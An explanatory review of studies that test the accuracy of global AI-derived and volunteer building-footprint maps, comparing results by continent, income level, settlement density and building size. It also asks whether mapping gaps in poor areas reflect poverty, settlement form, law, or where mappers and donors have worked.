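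The score describes a road's usual condition, so it can't show whether floodwater covers the road today. A new image may reveal a flooded stretch or a collapsed bridge if clouds don't hide it. Volunteers searched for such damage after the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela. Images from before the disaster show the bridge intact, and they rarely show how much weight a bridge can bear or whether guards at a checkpoint will let an aid truck pass. A planner can use the maps to find possible routes, but needs recent reports from drivers or residents to choose between them.

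## How accurate are the building maps in different regions?

The best public building maps are more accurate in the Americas and Oceania than in Africa and Asia. The difference between rich and poor countries is less consistent. The maps also rank differently depending on the test. A map's total building area for a continent can be almost exactly right even when the map has large errors in individual places.

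### A test on five continents

The broadest test is by Lahrichi and colleagues, who made none of the maps they compared. They checked TEMPO, the Global Building Atlas, Overture and GHSL against ORBITaL-Net, a public collection of 128,000 satellite images, each about 225 metres across. Thirty analysts had outlined 1.49 million buildings in these images, and a second analyst and then an expert reviewed the outlines. More than half of the images contain no buildings, so the test also penalises a map for showing buildings on empty land.

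The researchers divided the images into cells about 77 metres wide and compared the mapped building area in each cell with the labelled area. The average cell held about 150 square metres of building. The atlas and TEMPO were each off by an average of 51 square metres per cell, Overture by 60 and GHSL by about 116.

They also calculated R², which compares a map's errors with the variation between cells:

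R² = 1 − sum of (true area − mapped area)² ÷ sum of (true area − average true area)²

An R² of 1 means that every cell is right. An R² of 0 means that the map does no better than giving every cell the average area, and a negative R² means that it does worse. Because R² uses squared errors, large errors count for more. TEMPO made fewer very large errors than the atlas, so it had a higher R² (0.84 against 0.80) even though their average errors were almost the same.

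Suppose a map covers four cells:

| Cell | True building area (m²) | Mapped area (m²) | Error (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 | +300 |
| B | 500 | 200 | −300 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,400 | +400 |
| D | 1,500 | 1,100 | −400 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The area bias is zero because the total is correct. But the squared errors add up to 500,000, and the squared differences between the true areas and their average of 750 add up to 1,250,000, so R² is 1 − 500,000/1,250,000 = 0.60. Overture's results in Africa are similar, with a total only 0.4% too high but an R² of 0.62. An analyst could use such a map to estimate the building area of a large region, but not to decide which of two villages is bigger.

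The next table gives R² followed by area bias for each continent in the test.

| Continent | TEMPO | Global Building Atlas | Overture | GHSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.76, +14% | 0.72, +2% | 0.62, +0.4% | −0.37, +131% |
| Asia | 0.77, −11% | 0.70, −21% | 0.57, −37% | 0.59, +10% |
| North America | 0.90, −3% | 0.89, −4% | 0.88, −5% | 0.48, +41% |
| Oceania | 0.86, −3% | 0.81, −5% | 0.83, −5% | 0.42, +20% |
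| South America | 0.89, −8% | 0.92, +2% | 0.85, −13% | 0.73, +8% |

Without GHSL, the scores range from 0.81 to 0.92 in the Americas and Oceania, and from 0.57 to 0.77 in Africa and Asia. South America scores about as well as North America, so the gap isn't simply between the Global South and the rest of the world.

GHSL shows 2.3 times as much building area in Africa as the analysts labelled, and its negative R² means that using the average for every cell would have been closer. It may still put settlements in the right places. A map that showed exactly double the true area in each of the four cells above would rank them perfectly but have an R² of −1.8. Its squared correlation, the measure UN Global Pulse reported for its damage maps, would be 1. GHSL's African figures therefore need correcting before anyone uses them as amounts of building area, for example to value what a flood could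 destroy.

ORBITaL-Net has no images of Europe. Lahrichi and colleagues expect results there to resemble those in North America, but they couldn't check. Their tables don't show how many cells each continent contributed, so differences of a few hundredths between continents may not mean much.

### Rich, middle-income and poor countries

Lahrichi and colleagues also grouped their results by the World Bank's four income levels. The table again gives R² and area bias.

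| Income group | TEMPO | Global Building Atlas | Overture | GHSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.87, −4% | 0.83, −8% | 0.79, −13% | 0.49, +38% |
| Upper middle | 0.79, −12% | 0.73, −20% | 0.62, −35% | 0.64, +3% |
| Lower middle | 0.77, +19% | 0.74, +16% | 0.68, +18% | 0.02, +106% |
| Low | 0.79, −11% | 0.74, −16% | 0.62, −24% | 0.37, +32% |

TEMPO, the atlas and Overture were all most accurate in high-income countries. Across the other three income groups, accuracy doesn't fall steadily with income. TEMPO's R² is almost the same in all three, and so is the atlas's. Overture's total is 35% too low in upper-middle-income countries, 18% too high in lower-middle-income countries and 24% too low in low-income countries.

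China may explain much of the upper-middle-income shortfall. Zhu and colleagues list Microsoft's footprints as covering the world except China, and Google's product also excludes it, so Overture lacks its two main machine-drawn sources for the country. The atlas can also use a separate dataset of 280 million East Asian buildings, and its shortfall in this income group is smaller. Results for individual countries would settle the question, but Lahrichi and colleagues don't give them. If China is the reason, the gap reflects where companies map more than how well their models recognise buildings in middle-income countries.

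The excess in lower-middle-income countries is harder to interpret, because all four maps show more building there than the labels do, and the labels may show too little. The labelled images date from 2010 to 2020, with a median year of 2017, while the TEMPO map shows late 2023. The test counts anything built in between as an error. If the built area of a town grows by 4% a year, a perfect map from 2023 would show 27% more building than a label from 2017. TEMPO's excess in Africa is 14%, so the map could still be missing buildings in places that grew this fast.

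The age of the labels favours the atlas, whose images mostly date from 2019. Their age can't explain GHSL's excess in Africa, because the GHSL layer in the test represents 2020, and the building stock there can't have more than doubled in about three years.

Other faults in the labels have different effects. Where a satellite took its image at an angle, the analysts outlined visible walls as well as roofs, which makes the labelled area too large and the maps' totals look too low. Clouds hid the buildings in some images, so the labels omit those buildings and the test counts them as errors when the maps correctly show them.

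### Finding individual buildings

Balogun and colleagues tested how well three footprint products show individual buildings, and also scored four grids, in up to 135 cities, towns and other communities, many in the Global South. The reference outlines came from humanitarian mapping campaigns, World Bank projects, the SpaceNet 7 collection and a survey of informal settlements in Cape Town. The table gives the median across study areas, so a small town counts as much as a large city.

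| Product | Unit tested | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overture | Single buildings | 0.720 | 0.926 | 0.786 | +9.3% |
| Global Building Atlas | Single buildings | 0.533 | 0.721 | 0.564 | +12.4% |
| 3D-GloBFP | Single buildings | 0.462 | 0.449 | 0.458 | −4.5% |
| Google 2.5D Temporal | 10-metre cells | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.680 | +12.3% |
| WSF Tracker | 10-metre cells | 0.485 | 0.796 | 0.568 | +171.9% |
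| Google 2.5D Temporal | 100-metre cells | 0.651 | 0.995 | 0.782 | +16.5% |
| TEMPO | 100-metre cells | 0.703 | 0.995 | 0.821 | +14.6% |
| GHSL | 100-metre cells | 0.727 | 0.978 | 0.813 | +54.4% |
| WSF Tracker | 100-metre cells | 0.888 | 0.974 | 0.904 | +184.5% |

Scores for individual buildings, small cells and large cells aren't comparable, because it is much easier to place buildings in the correct hectare than to locate each one. The WSF Tracker has the highest F1 score at 100 metres but shows nearly three times the true building area. It maps the extent of settlements rather than the area under roofs, so it is better for finding where people live than for estimating building area.

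Overture's results differ between the two studies. In this test, it was clearly the best of the footprint maps and slightly overestimated the amount of building. In the test by Lahrichi and colleagues, it was less accurate than the atlas and TEMPO, and its total was 20% too low.

The reference data probably account for much of the difference, because many of them draw on OSM, as Overture does. In the median study area, the overlap between Overture's matched outlines and the reference outlines was 0.965. Shifting the outline of a 10-metre-square house by 18 centimetres would reduce its overlap to that level. Two people tracing the same roof from a satellite image would rarely agree so closely, so many of the pairs are probably copies of one outline. Overture scored lower against SpaceNet 7 even though Balogun and colleagues made that test easier by accepting an overlap of 0.25 instead of the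 usual 0.5.

Volunteers have already mapped the campaign areas, so Overture would probably do worse in a district that no campaign has reached. The ORBITaL-Net labels are a fairer test of Overture because analysts drew them separately from OSM.

Balogun and colleagues grouped their results by building density and size rather than by region. They suggest that some of the differences in accuracy between regions come from how easy the buildings are to make out in satellite images.

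### Sparse land, dense cities and small houses

The grid products were usually least accurate where buildings were sparse, with the lowest F1 scores in square kilometres with fewer than 20 buildings and the highest in those with more than 300. The rank correlation between F1 and building density was 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that F1 always rises with density. For footprint maps, the link with density was weaker and less consistent.

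Part of this pattern comes from the way F1 is calculated. Suppose a grid correctly marks every built-up cell in two areas of 100 cells each, but also marks five empty cells as built-up in each area. In a city with 90 built-up cells, precision is 90 ÷ 95 and F1 is 0.97. In farmland with five built-up cells, precision is 5 ÷ 10 and F1 is 0.67. The five errors matter more in farmland, where half of the places a team might visit would be empty.

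Lahrichi and colleagues found almost the opposite when they measured building area. TEMPO's R² was about 0.80 in areas with fewer than 1,500 people per square kilometre and 0.69 in denser ones. Overture's R² fell from 0.67 in moderately dense areas to 0.46 in the densest, where it underestimated total building area by 25%. GHSL was the exception and did slightly better in dense cities.

The two findings are compatible. In a dense city almost every cell contains a building, so a map can easily mark the right cells and still get the building area wrong. In open country the hard part is telling which cells have any buildings. R² also depends on how much the true building area varies, so the same average error can give a lower R² in a uniformly dense district than in a mixed one.

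Sparse settlement causes similar problems in Europe. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) compares building detections from Sentinel-2 images with Poland's official topographic database. The models overestimated building area in every type of settlement. The excess in square metres was largest in city centres and other dense districts, but the excess as a share of true building area was largest in scattered rural settlements. The models were experimental and not any of the global products, but the result suggests that some of the error in rural Africa would occur wherever houses stand far apart.

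The maps are also less reliable for small buildings. Balogun and colleagues found no matching reference building for 71% of footprints between 20 and 40 square metres in Overture, 78% in 3D-GloBFP and 81% in the atlas. Some of the unmatched footprints are rocks, sheds or fragments of larger buildings, but others may be homes missing from the reference data, so deleting all small footprints could remove real homes.

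The atlas also tended to miss smaller buildings. The median size of the buildings it missed was 63 square metres, compared with 98 for those it matched. For Overture, both medians were about 87 square metres. The atlas and 3D-GloBFP both did worse where buildings averaged less than 80 square metres.

### Four maps of Africa

No African government has openly published a national building dataset against which researchers could check these maps. Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues (2024), in *Building footprint data for countries in Africa*, therefore compared four maps with one another: Ecopia's, Google's second edition, Microsoft's and OSM's. They used the versions available in January 2023 and divided the continent into cells about 100 metres wide. A cell counted as settled on a map if it contained any part of a building. For each pair of maps they calculated

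agreement = cells settled on both maps ÷ cells settled on at least one

Google's and Ecopia's maps generally agreed most, with a median agreement of 0.60 across countries. Two maps would have this level of agreement if each showed 100 settled cells and they had 75 in common, because 75 is 60% of the 125 cells that at least one map shows as settled. The median was 0.33 for pairs that included Microsoft's map and 0.21 for pairs that included OSM.

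Gaps in coverage caused much of the disagreement between the maps. In Oromia, a large region of Ethiopia, Google's map had 14.8 million buildings, Ecopia's 13.2 million and Microsoft's 2.2 million. Microsoft's map had none in Kinshasa, the capital of the DRC. Microsoft left out places where its images were from before 2014, and places where it thought detections were unlikely, based broadly on distance from roads and population centres. Such a rule tends to exclude remote villages. Google's map also had gaps, often in areas of conflict, such as Cabo Delgado in Mozambique and North Kivu in the DRC.

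The maps agreed more closely in cities. In Southern Africa, median agreement among the three company maps rose from 0.65 in rural areas to 0.94 in urban centres. The share of buildings in rural areas also differed between maps. In the median country, it was 50% in Ecopia's map, 44% in Google's, 38% in Microsoft's and 34% in OSM's. An analyst who switched from Ecopia's map to Microsoft's could therefore conclude that the same country was more urban.

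OSM had the fewest buildings overall, but it had more than Microsoft's map in 264 of 879 provinces and similar units. The best map for a whole country may therefore be a poor choice for one of its provinces.

Differences in what counts as a building also affect the comparison. OSM's data for Morocco and Western Sahara include 6,812 greenhouses, and in the towns of Western Sahara a single OSM outline often covers a whole city block.

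Disagreement between maps is firmer evidence than agreement, because if one map shows buildings in a cell and another doesn't, at least one of them is wrong or out of date. Google and Microsoft have both since released new editions, so some of the gaps may have closed.

### Results from individual cities

*Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared Google's and Microsoft's footprints with OSM in five cities. The table gives the average overlap between matched outlines, where 1 means identical. The Berlin footprints came from a combined Google and Microsoft dataset.

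| City | Buildings in OSM | Buildings in Microsoft's data | Overlap, Microsoft and OSM | Overlap, Google and OSM | Median building (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 791,895 | 1,363,472 | 0.84 | Not tested | 217 |
| Berlin | 499,530 | 362,174 | 0.68 | Not tested | 109 |
| Accra | 292,038 | 1,316,415 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 101 |
| Nairobi | 500,238 | 325,532 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 111 |
| Caracas | 12,395 | 179,303 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 74 |

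Building outlines matched OpenStreetMap (OSM) better in the two rich cities, but OSM is a weak standard where it is incomplete. In Caracas, 96% of Google's 387,049 buildings had no counterpart in OSM, which had only 12,395 buildings. Most of Google's buildings there are probably real. Houston's high score may be inflated, because some of the OSM outlines there could be copies of Microsoft's early footprints.

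Building size explains only part of the difference, since Berlin's median building is about as large as Nairobi's, yet its outlines overlapped much better. Merged and split buildings probably explain more of the rest than misplaced outlines do. In Caracas, 24% of the OSM outlines overlapped more than one of Google's. Microsoft's outlines were only 1.2 to 1.4 metres from OSM's in all five cities, measured at the corners the researchers matched. A shift of 1.4 metres along one side would still leave a square house of the median Caracas size with an overlap of about 0.72, well above the 0.46 they found.

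*Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints* (2026) compares 11 datasets with 201,511 buildings that trained interpreters drew from sharp images of ten cities, rather than with OSM, which is incomplete. On average, the datasets had 34% fewer buildings than the interpreters drew, but only 15% less building area. Merging neighbouring houses into one outline would produce this pattern.

The next table gives median results for three of the datasets. A match required an overlap of at least 0.3, a looser rule than the usual 0.5.

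| Dataset | Cities | Precision, buildings | Recall, buildings | Recall, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Google | 2 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| OSM | 10 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Two-thirds of Google's buildings counted as errors, but some of them were real. Where the interpreters drew a connected block as one building, Google's map often divided it into several, and at most one of those could match. Google's precision was higher, at 0.69, when measured by area. The median results for the three datasets come from different sets of cities, so they aren't a fair ranking.

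Combining datasets may recover some of the missing buildings. *Integrating Microsoft Building Footprints and OpenStreetMap to Improve Building Representation* (Fonte, Patriarca and Duarte, 2026) found that the merged data captured 87% of the buildings on a detailed topographic map. The study area included towns and countryside, but a single area can't show how well the method would work elsewhere.

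The ten-city benchmark is a limited guide to regional differences. Five of its cities are in China and only one, Durban, is in Africa. The benchmark covers established districts and leaves out the fast-growing edges of cities, so that new construction wouldn't count against the maps. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes the newest neighbourhoods, where a map made from old images would miss the most homes.

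## Do the gaps follow poverty or a lack of data?

Building maps tend to be worse in poor places than in rich ones, but poverty alone doesn't explain this. In 2023, OpenStreetMap was more complete in the world's least developed cities than in moderately developed ones, largely because humanitarian volunteers had worked there. AI-derived maps of Africa agree with each other more often in wealthier places, but those places also tend to be more densely built, and researchers have not yet separated the effects of wealth and density.

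### Five possible causes

A poor village could be missing from a map because its people are poor, or because of something that often goes with poverty. The table lists five possible causes and what researchers should find if each one matters.

| Possible cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Poverty itself | A poor village has more missing houses than a richer one with similar roofs, density, images and training labels |
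| Few labels or poor images | Gaps shrink when a model gets local examples or newer images, in rich and poor places alike |
| Settlement form | Maps miss small, scattered or touching houses everywhere, including in rich countries |
| Law | Gaps stop at national borders and cover rich and poor districts alike |
| Attention of mappers and donors | Completeness jumps after a campaign, and equally poor places differ widely |

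A village can be poorly mapped for several reasons at once. Google's *Using AI to map Africa's buildings* links poverty to makeshift housing, and says that small, makeshift buildings are hard to tell apart in dense neighbourhoods. Poverty then affects the map through the size and shape of the houses, so a better model could find more of these homes even if the residents stayed as poor.

Training data can also be scarcest outside the poorest area. Development Seed (2018), a mapping company, trained a model to find high-voltage pylons in Pakistan. The model worked fairly well in the mountainous desert but produced many more false detections in the eastern farmland, where the team had no training data. The east is generally better off, so the errors followed the lack of training data rather than poverty. The change of landscape may also have contributed, and the result may not hold for houses.

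### Hand-drawn buildings in 13,189 cities

The largest study of the question looked at OSM, where people have drawn most of the buildings by hand. In *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data*, Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) estimated how completely OSM mapped the buildings in 13,189 urban centres. Each had at least 50,000 people, and together they held about half of the world's population.

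The researchers had reference data for 6,633 of the centres, partly from governments and partly from Microsoft's footprints. They used it to train a model to predict the building area in each square kilometre from population, land cover, night-time lights, roads and the local Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and living standards. They then measured completeness by dividing the building area in OSM by the estimated real building area. Completeness averaged 24% across all the centres and was below 20% in 69% of them.

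The next table groups the centres by level of development. Its last column is a rough calculation that removes the share of OSM data that came from organised humanitarian mapping. For the least developed group, the calculation is 28% × (1 − 0.523), or about 13%.

| Human development | Urban centres | Completeness | Humanitarian share of the data | Completeness without that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
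| Low | 2,289 | 28% | 52.3% | 13% |
| Medium | 4,960 | 15% | 30.3% | 10% |
| High | 3,883 | 17% | 15.8% | 14% |
| Very high | 1,967 | 59% | 2.1% | 58% |

Completeness did not rise steadily with development, as the least developed cities had the second-highest completeness. Herfort and colleagues attribute this to humanitarian mapping since 2015. The last column supports their explanation, because the three lower groups look much alike once the humanitarian data is removed. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of humanitarian mapping, since other volunteers might have mapped some of the same buildings later.

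Humanitarian mapping doesn't explain the lead of the most developed cities. Without the data from humanitarian mappers, these cities' maps would be about four times as complete as those of any other group. OSM began in Western European cities in the early 2000s, so mappers there have had longer to work. Residents of richer places are also more likely to have the Internet access and free time to edit a map. These advantages come partly from wealth, and the study doesn't measure them separately.

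Individual cities often don't fit the pattern. OSM had only 26% of the building area in Las Vegas but 71% in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. Even in Abidjan, whole neighbourhoods were missing. Within Africa, completeness was particularly low in Egypt and Ethiopia and much higher in Tanzania and Uganda, although Egypt is the richest of the four.

Well-mapped cities also tended to be near other well-mapped cities. In sub-Saharan Africa, this clustering increased between 2014 and 2023. Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbouring cities are no more alike than distant ones, rose from 0.12 to 0.32. Regional mapping campaigns could produce such clusters, but so could similar incomes and laws, which neighbouring cities often share. The clustering is therefore weak evidence for any one cause.

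The development index is both an input to the model and the basis for grouping the cities, which could bias the comparison. If Microsoft's footprints omit many homes in poor cities, a model trained on them will underestimate the amount of building there, and OSM will look more complete than it is. But even if the model underestimated building by 20% in the least developed cities and made no such error elsewhere, true completeness in those cities would be about 22%, still above the 15% and 17% of the next two groups.

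These results describe only cities. Volunteers tend to map cities better than the countryside, but a rural district that had a humanitarian mapping campaign may be mapped more completely than the areas around it.

### What the law explains in China

Herfort and colleagues found that volunteers had mapped hardly any buildings in Chinese cities, and attributed this to legislation that prevents OSM mapping. China's Surveying and Mapping Law requires organisations that make maps to hold a state licence. Foreign organisations and individuals also need official approval and a Chinese partner. OSM lets anyone edit the map, which doesn't fit these rules.

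China has several building datasets of its own, including GABLE, which had the highest overall score of the 11 datasets in *Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints*, so the gap doesn't come from a shortage of images or technical skill. A user who relies only on OSM could mistake a legal restriction for a lack of data about China.

Some of the largest gaps in corporate maps also cover both rich and poor places. *From Footprints to Functions* describes OpenBuildingMap, which merges buildings from OSM, Google and Microsoft. It relies mainly on OSM in China, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan because neither company has footprints there. Poverty can't be the common cause, since South Korea and Taiwan are rich. Law is a likely reason in at least some of these places. Microsoft said it left mainland China, Japan and Korea out of its road data because of restrictions on aerial images.

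China may also explain part of the dip in the middle of the development table, because its national index falls in the "high" range. If 1,500 of the 3,883 centres in that group were Chinese and OSM had almost none of their buildings, the other 2,383 would average about 28% completeness, the same as the least developed group.

India probably has a similar effect on the "medium" group. Most Indian cities were also hardly mapped, and average completeness across South Asia's 3,997 urban centres was 9%. A group average can therefore depend heavily on one or two large countries, regardless of how development and mapping are generally related.

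### What has changed since 2023

The development gap in OSM has changed little in later data. GIScience Heidelberg's *Analysis of OSM building data completeness using new data* repeats the study with more cities and with OSM data up to May 2024. Average completeness had risen by 2.8% since January 2023, more slowly than in earlier years. The increase was 3.5% in the least developed cities, 2.0% in the medium group, 2.9% in the high group and 3.7% in the most developed. These are probably percentage points, and adding them to the 2023 figures would leave the four groups in the same order.

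In the least developed cities, map completeness tended to stay level after volunteers had mapped the area, which suggests that they worked in one-off campaigns. Without regular updates, a map of a fast-growing city goes out of date even if it was nearly complete when the campaign ended.

Completeness rose quickly in some places. Among urban centres over 150 square kilometres, Lagos had the largest increase, and five of the 20 largest increases were in Nigeria. Completeness also rose by 37.9% in Montreal, so rich cities had large gaps too.

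Fila, Štampach and Herfort (2025) examined the buildings in OSM that contributors had marked as AI-generated by 1 January 2024. According to GIScience Heidelberg's summary, *New Paper "AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap"*, countries with more people had more of these buildings, but the number was unrelated to a country's development index or the size of its mapping community. General and humanitarian mapping both depend more on development and local activity.

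AI-assisted mapping may therefore reach countries with few volunteers, but its coverage has been uneven. The United States, Nigeria, Algeria, India and Kenya had 75% of the AI-generated buildings. A fairly small group of mappers probably added most of these buildings, so the pattern may largely reflect where those mappers chose to work. That Nigeria is among the five countries suggests that AI-derived outlines account for some of its recent growth in OSM, though neither analysis tests this.

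People who use merged maps now depend less on where volunteers have worked. In OpenBuildingMap, OSM supplies 23% of the nearly 2.7 billion buildings, Google 59% and Microsoft 18%. The 2023 figures for OSM therefore can't show how complete a merged map is.

Donors and companies have also influenced where AI-derived maps exist. *The quiet revolution in settlement mapping*, published by GRID3, traces GRID3's settlement work to the campaign against polio in northern Nigeria in the early 2010s, when mapping settlements required supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Gates Foundation later paid Ecopia to map settlements across sub-Saharan Africa. In these cases, poor places got better maps because a donor considered their health needs urgent. An equally poor place without such a programme might have had to wait.

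### Where AI-derived maps agree in Africa

*Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* (Sekara, Martini and colleagues, 2024) compared maps from Google, Meta and GRID3 in 42 African countries. The researchers worked at the IT University of Copenhagen and UNICEF, not for a map maker. Like Chamberlain and colleagues, they measured agreement using cells about 100 metres wide and ignored cells that both maps showed as empty.

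Agreement averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.23 in Somalia to 0.62 in Lesotho. The maps disagree partly because they define settlements differently. GRID3 outlines whole settlements, including the land between and around the houses. In Madagascar, GRID3 had 6.7 settled cells per square kilometre, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 in the other two maps.

The researchers therefore calculated the highest agreement possible given the number of settled cells on each map. If one map has 100 settled cells and another has 1,000, agreement can't exceed 0.1, even if all 100 cells appear on both. Rwanda's agreement was 0.57 out of a possible 0.64, so its maps differed mostly in how much land they showed as settled. Madagascar's was 0.31 out of a possible 0.56, so its maps also differed in where they showed settlements.

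Larger cells removed much of the disagreement in some very poor countries. Doubling the cell width to 200 metres raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.64 in Burundi and from 0.57 to 0.75 in Rwanda, both densely populated. In Djibouti and Gabon, agreement rose only from 0.37 to 0.39 even with cells 3 kilometres wide. Gabon is much richer than Burundi, so national wealth doesn't explain the difference. Gabon's thinly populated forest is a more likely reason.

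Across regions within countries, agreement tended to rise with the Human Development Index. The correlation was 0.41, so a straight-line relationship with the index accounts for about 17% of the variation in agreement.

Sekara and colleagues then tried to predict agreement for individual cells. They used the cells that at least one map showed as settled, about 108 million in the 37 countries where all three maps existed. All three maps agreed on only 24.2% of these cells.

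The model was a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of agreement while the others stay the same. The factors were night-time lights, settlement type, the Relative Wealth Index, and the index's estimated error. The index is a modelled estimate of how wealthy a small area is compared with the rest of its country.

| Factor | Change in the odds that all three maps agree |
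|---|---|
| Relative wealth, one standard deviation higher | × 1.57 |
| Very low-density rural land, compared with suburbs | × 0.62 |
| Low-density rural land, compared with suburbs | × 0.91 |
| Rural cluster, compared with suburbs | × 1.22 |
| Dense urban cluster, compared with suburbs | × 1.25 |
| Urban centre, compared with suburbs | × 1.17 |
| Night-time lights | Almost none |

Relative wealth was the strongest single predictor of agreement between the maps, with an odds ratio of 1.57. If the maps agree on 24.2% of cells in an average area, multiplying the odds by 1.57 raises agreement to about 33%.

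Settlement type mattered about as much at the extremes. The odds are 1.61 times as high in a suburb as on very low-density rural land (1 ÷ 0.62). The maps were three times as likely to agree in densely populated areas as in thinly populated ones in Angola, 2.5 times as likely in Côte d'Ivoire, and only 1.22 times as likely in Rwanda.

Together, these factors predicted agreement poorly. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on cells where the maps agree and cells where they don't, was 0.615, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model did not include image dates, cloud cover, roof size or the number of training labels nearby, any of which could explain part of the apparent effect of wealth.

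A revised version of the study appeared in a journal in 2025 under the same title. It replaces GRID3's map with Microsoft's and covers 44 countries instead of 42. It also finds that geographic and socio-economic factors considerably affect agreement, but emphasises that the pattern varies greatly between countries. The figures above come from the 2024 version, so they don't cover Microsoft's map.

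Low agreement also doesn't mean that every map is missing homes. If Google's map correctly shows all 80 settled cells in a district and Meta's shows only 40 of them, their agreement is 0.5, even though Google's map is complete. A village that all three maps miss doesn't enter the analysis. Researchers need reference data to find out whether maps omit more poor households than rich ones.

### Comparing recall between groups

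Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024), in *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, compared four building datasets with the real buildings in Tanzania and the Philippines. They asked whether the maps treated different groups of places equally, using a standard from machine learning called equality of opportunity. For a building map, it means that a real building has the same chance of appearing on the map whichever group it belongs to:

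recall in group A = recall in group B

In this hypothetical example, a map shows the same number of buildings in two areas but fails the test.

| | Wealthier area | Poorer area |
|---|---|---|
| Real buildings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real buildings on the map | 900 | 600 |
| False buildings on the map | 50 | 350 |
| Total on the map | 950 | 950 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The map omits 100 homes in the wealthier area and 400 in the poorer one. Its false discovery rate, the share of mapped buildings that aren't real, is 5% in the wealthier area and 37% in the poorer one. A planner who compared only the totals would not see these differences. A field team in the poorer area would miss more homes and make more wasted trips.

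Equality of opportunity measures only the homes missing from the map. A map that found 900 real buildings in each area would pass even if most of the other shapes it marked as buildings in the poorer area were rocks. Inness (2020), writing about fairness in disaster-risk models, describes a stricter standard called equalized odds, which also compares false positives between groups.

Gevaert and colleagues tested datasets from Google, Microsoft, Overture and OSM. They grouped places by relative wealth, population density, share of urban and rural land, and building size. All the datasets were less accurate than the team had expected. OSM and Google's footprints with a confidence score above 0.7 had the best balance between missing and false buildings, and Google's results varied less from place to place.

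Recall differed most between urban and rural places. In Tanzania, recall for OSM and Overture was also particularly unequal by wealth and population density. Overture starts from OSM's buildings, so some of its gaps may come from OSM.

The OSM study by Herfort and colleagues found that Tanzania's cities were comparatively well mapped. The two findings are compatible if volunteers concentrated on cities and certain rural areas, leaving many villages with little mapping.

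The biases differed between datasets and between the two countries. If poverty alone determined which homes were missing from the maps, the same places would probably have low recall in every dataset. Differences in images, training data and volunteer activity must account for at least part of the pattern. But data from two countries isn't enough to tell which of these matters most, or whether the results apply elsewhere.

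Newer tests don't settle whether the gaps follow poverty or a lack of data. Balogun and colleagues compared maps by building density and size rather than by wealth, and the ten-city benchmark leaves out the newest neighbourhoods.

### Settlements that only some maps show

Comparing several maps of the same settlement removes some of the uncertainty, because the residents' income and the shape of their houses don't change between maps. *Narrowing the gap for city building height predictions* compares building data for Nairobi, Quito and Kathmandu. Mukuru, an informal settlement in Nairobi, was missing from Microsoft's footprints, but Google's model had detected it and OSM contributors had mapped part of it.

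Another company's model detected Mukuru, so neither poverty nor small roofs can fully explain why it was missing from Microsoft's map. Microsoft may have used an older or less suitable image, or its model may have been worse at recognising tightly packed roofs. The footprints have no reliable dates, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

In all three cities, the median building in Google's data measured 55 to 62 square metres, compared with 100 to 530 in Microsoft's. Microsoft's map may have omitted small buildings, merged them into larger shapes, or both.

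However, Google's model doesn't always do better in informal settlements. *GlobalBuildingMap* visually compares its map with Google's in two parts of Cairo. Both maps showed the buildings accurately in a planned district, but in a dense informal area Google's map missed many buildings that GlobalBuildingMap included, even though GlobalBuildingMap used coarser images. Higher-resolution images therefore don't guarantee that a model will find more of the buildings.

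This example was chosen for GlobalBuildingMap's own paper, and one neighbourhood can't show which map is better overall. But together with Mukuru, it suggests that how well a map covers a poor settlement depends partly on who made the map. Existing models and images could reveal some of the missing homes, so agencies don't always need to wait for new technology.

### Why wealth is hard to isolate

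Poor people are more likely to live in rural areas, where maps often do worse. If a map found 90% of houses in towns and 60% of scattered rural houses, regardless of who lived in them, it would still tend to miss a larger share of poor people's houses.

| | Wealthier district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| Town houses | 800 | 200 |
| Town houses found | 720 | 180 |
| Scattered rural houses | 200 | 800 |
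| Scattered rural houses found | 120 | 480 |
| Recall in the district | 84% | 66% |

An audit by wealth would find a gap of 18 percentage points, even though the model finds rich and poor families' houses of the same type equally often. The gap comes entirely from where the houses are. Rural location is a confounder because it affects how often the model finds a house and is also linked to wealth.

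The gap would still matter to a relief agency even if rural location explained it, because the map omits 340 homes in the poorer district and 160 in the wealthier one, and families in those homes could miss out on help. But the remedy would be different. Better training data for scattered houses would narrow this gap, while more labels from poor city neighbourhoods probably wouldn't.

People may have small houses because they are poor, so comparing only houses with the same roof size removes one of the ways poverty causes homes to go missing from the map. That comparison can show whether a model performs differently for rich and poor people with similar houses, but it would understate how many more poor families are missing. An audit should therefore report the gap before and after adjusting for roof size.

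The Relative Wealth Index is itself an uncertain estimate. Chi, Fang and colleagues (2022) produced it with machine learning from satellite data, mobile phone networks and topographic maps. An area may score high partly because of features that also make buildings easier to detect, such as large roofs or wide streets. Map accuracy could then rise with the index even if residents' wealth had no effect on accuracy.

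Each cell of the index is also 2.4 kilometres wide and covers the same area as 576 of the 100-metre cells in the African comparison, so a slum and the wealthy estate next to it can have the same score. The index ranks places within their own country. An area with an average score in South Africa may be much richer than one with the same score in Burundi, but a model that combines the two countries treats them as equally wealthy.

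Comparisons by national income hide even larger local differences. Lahrichi and colleagues compared accuracy between country income groups, but each group combines capitals with remote villages. In Mozambique, Sekara and colleagues measured agreement of 0.87 in the capital, Maputo, and 0.12 in Cabo Delgado, the poorest region.

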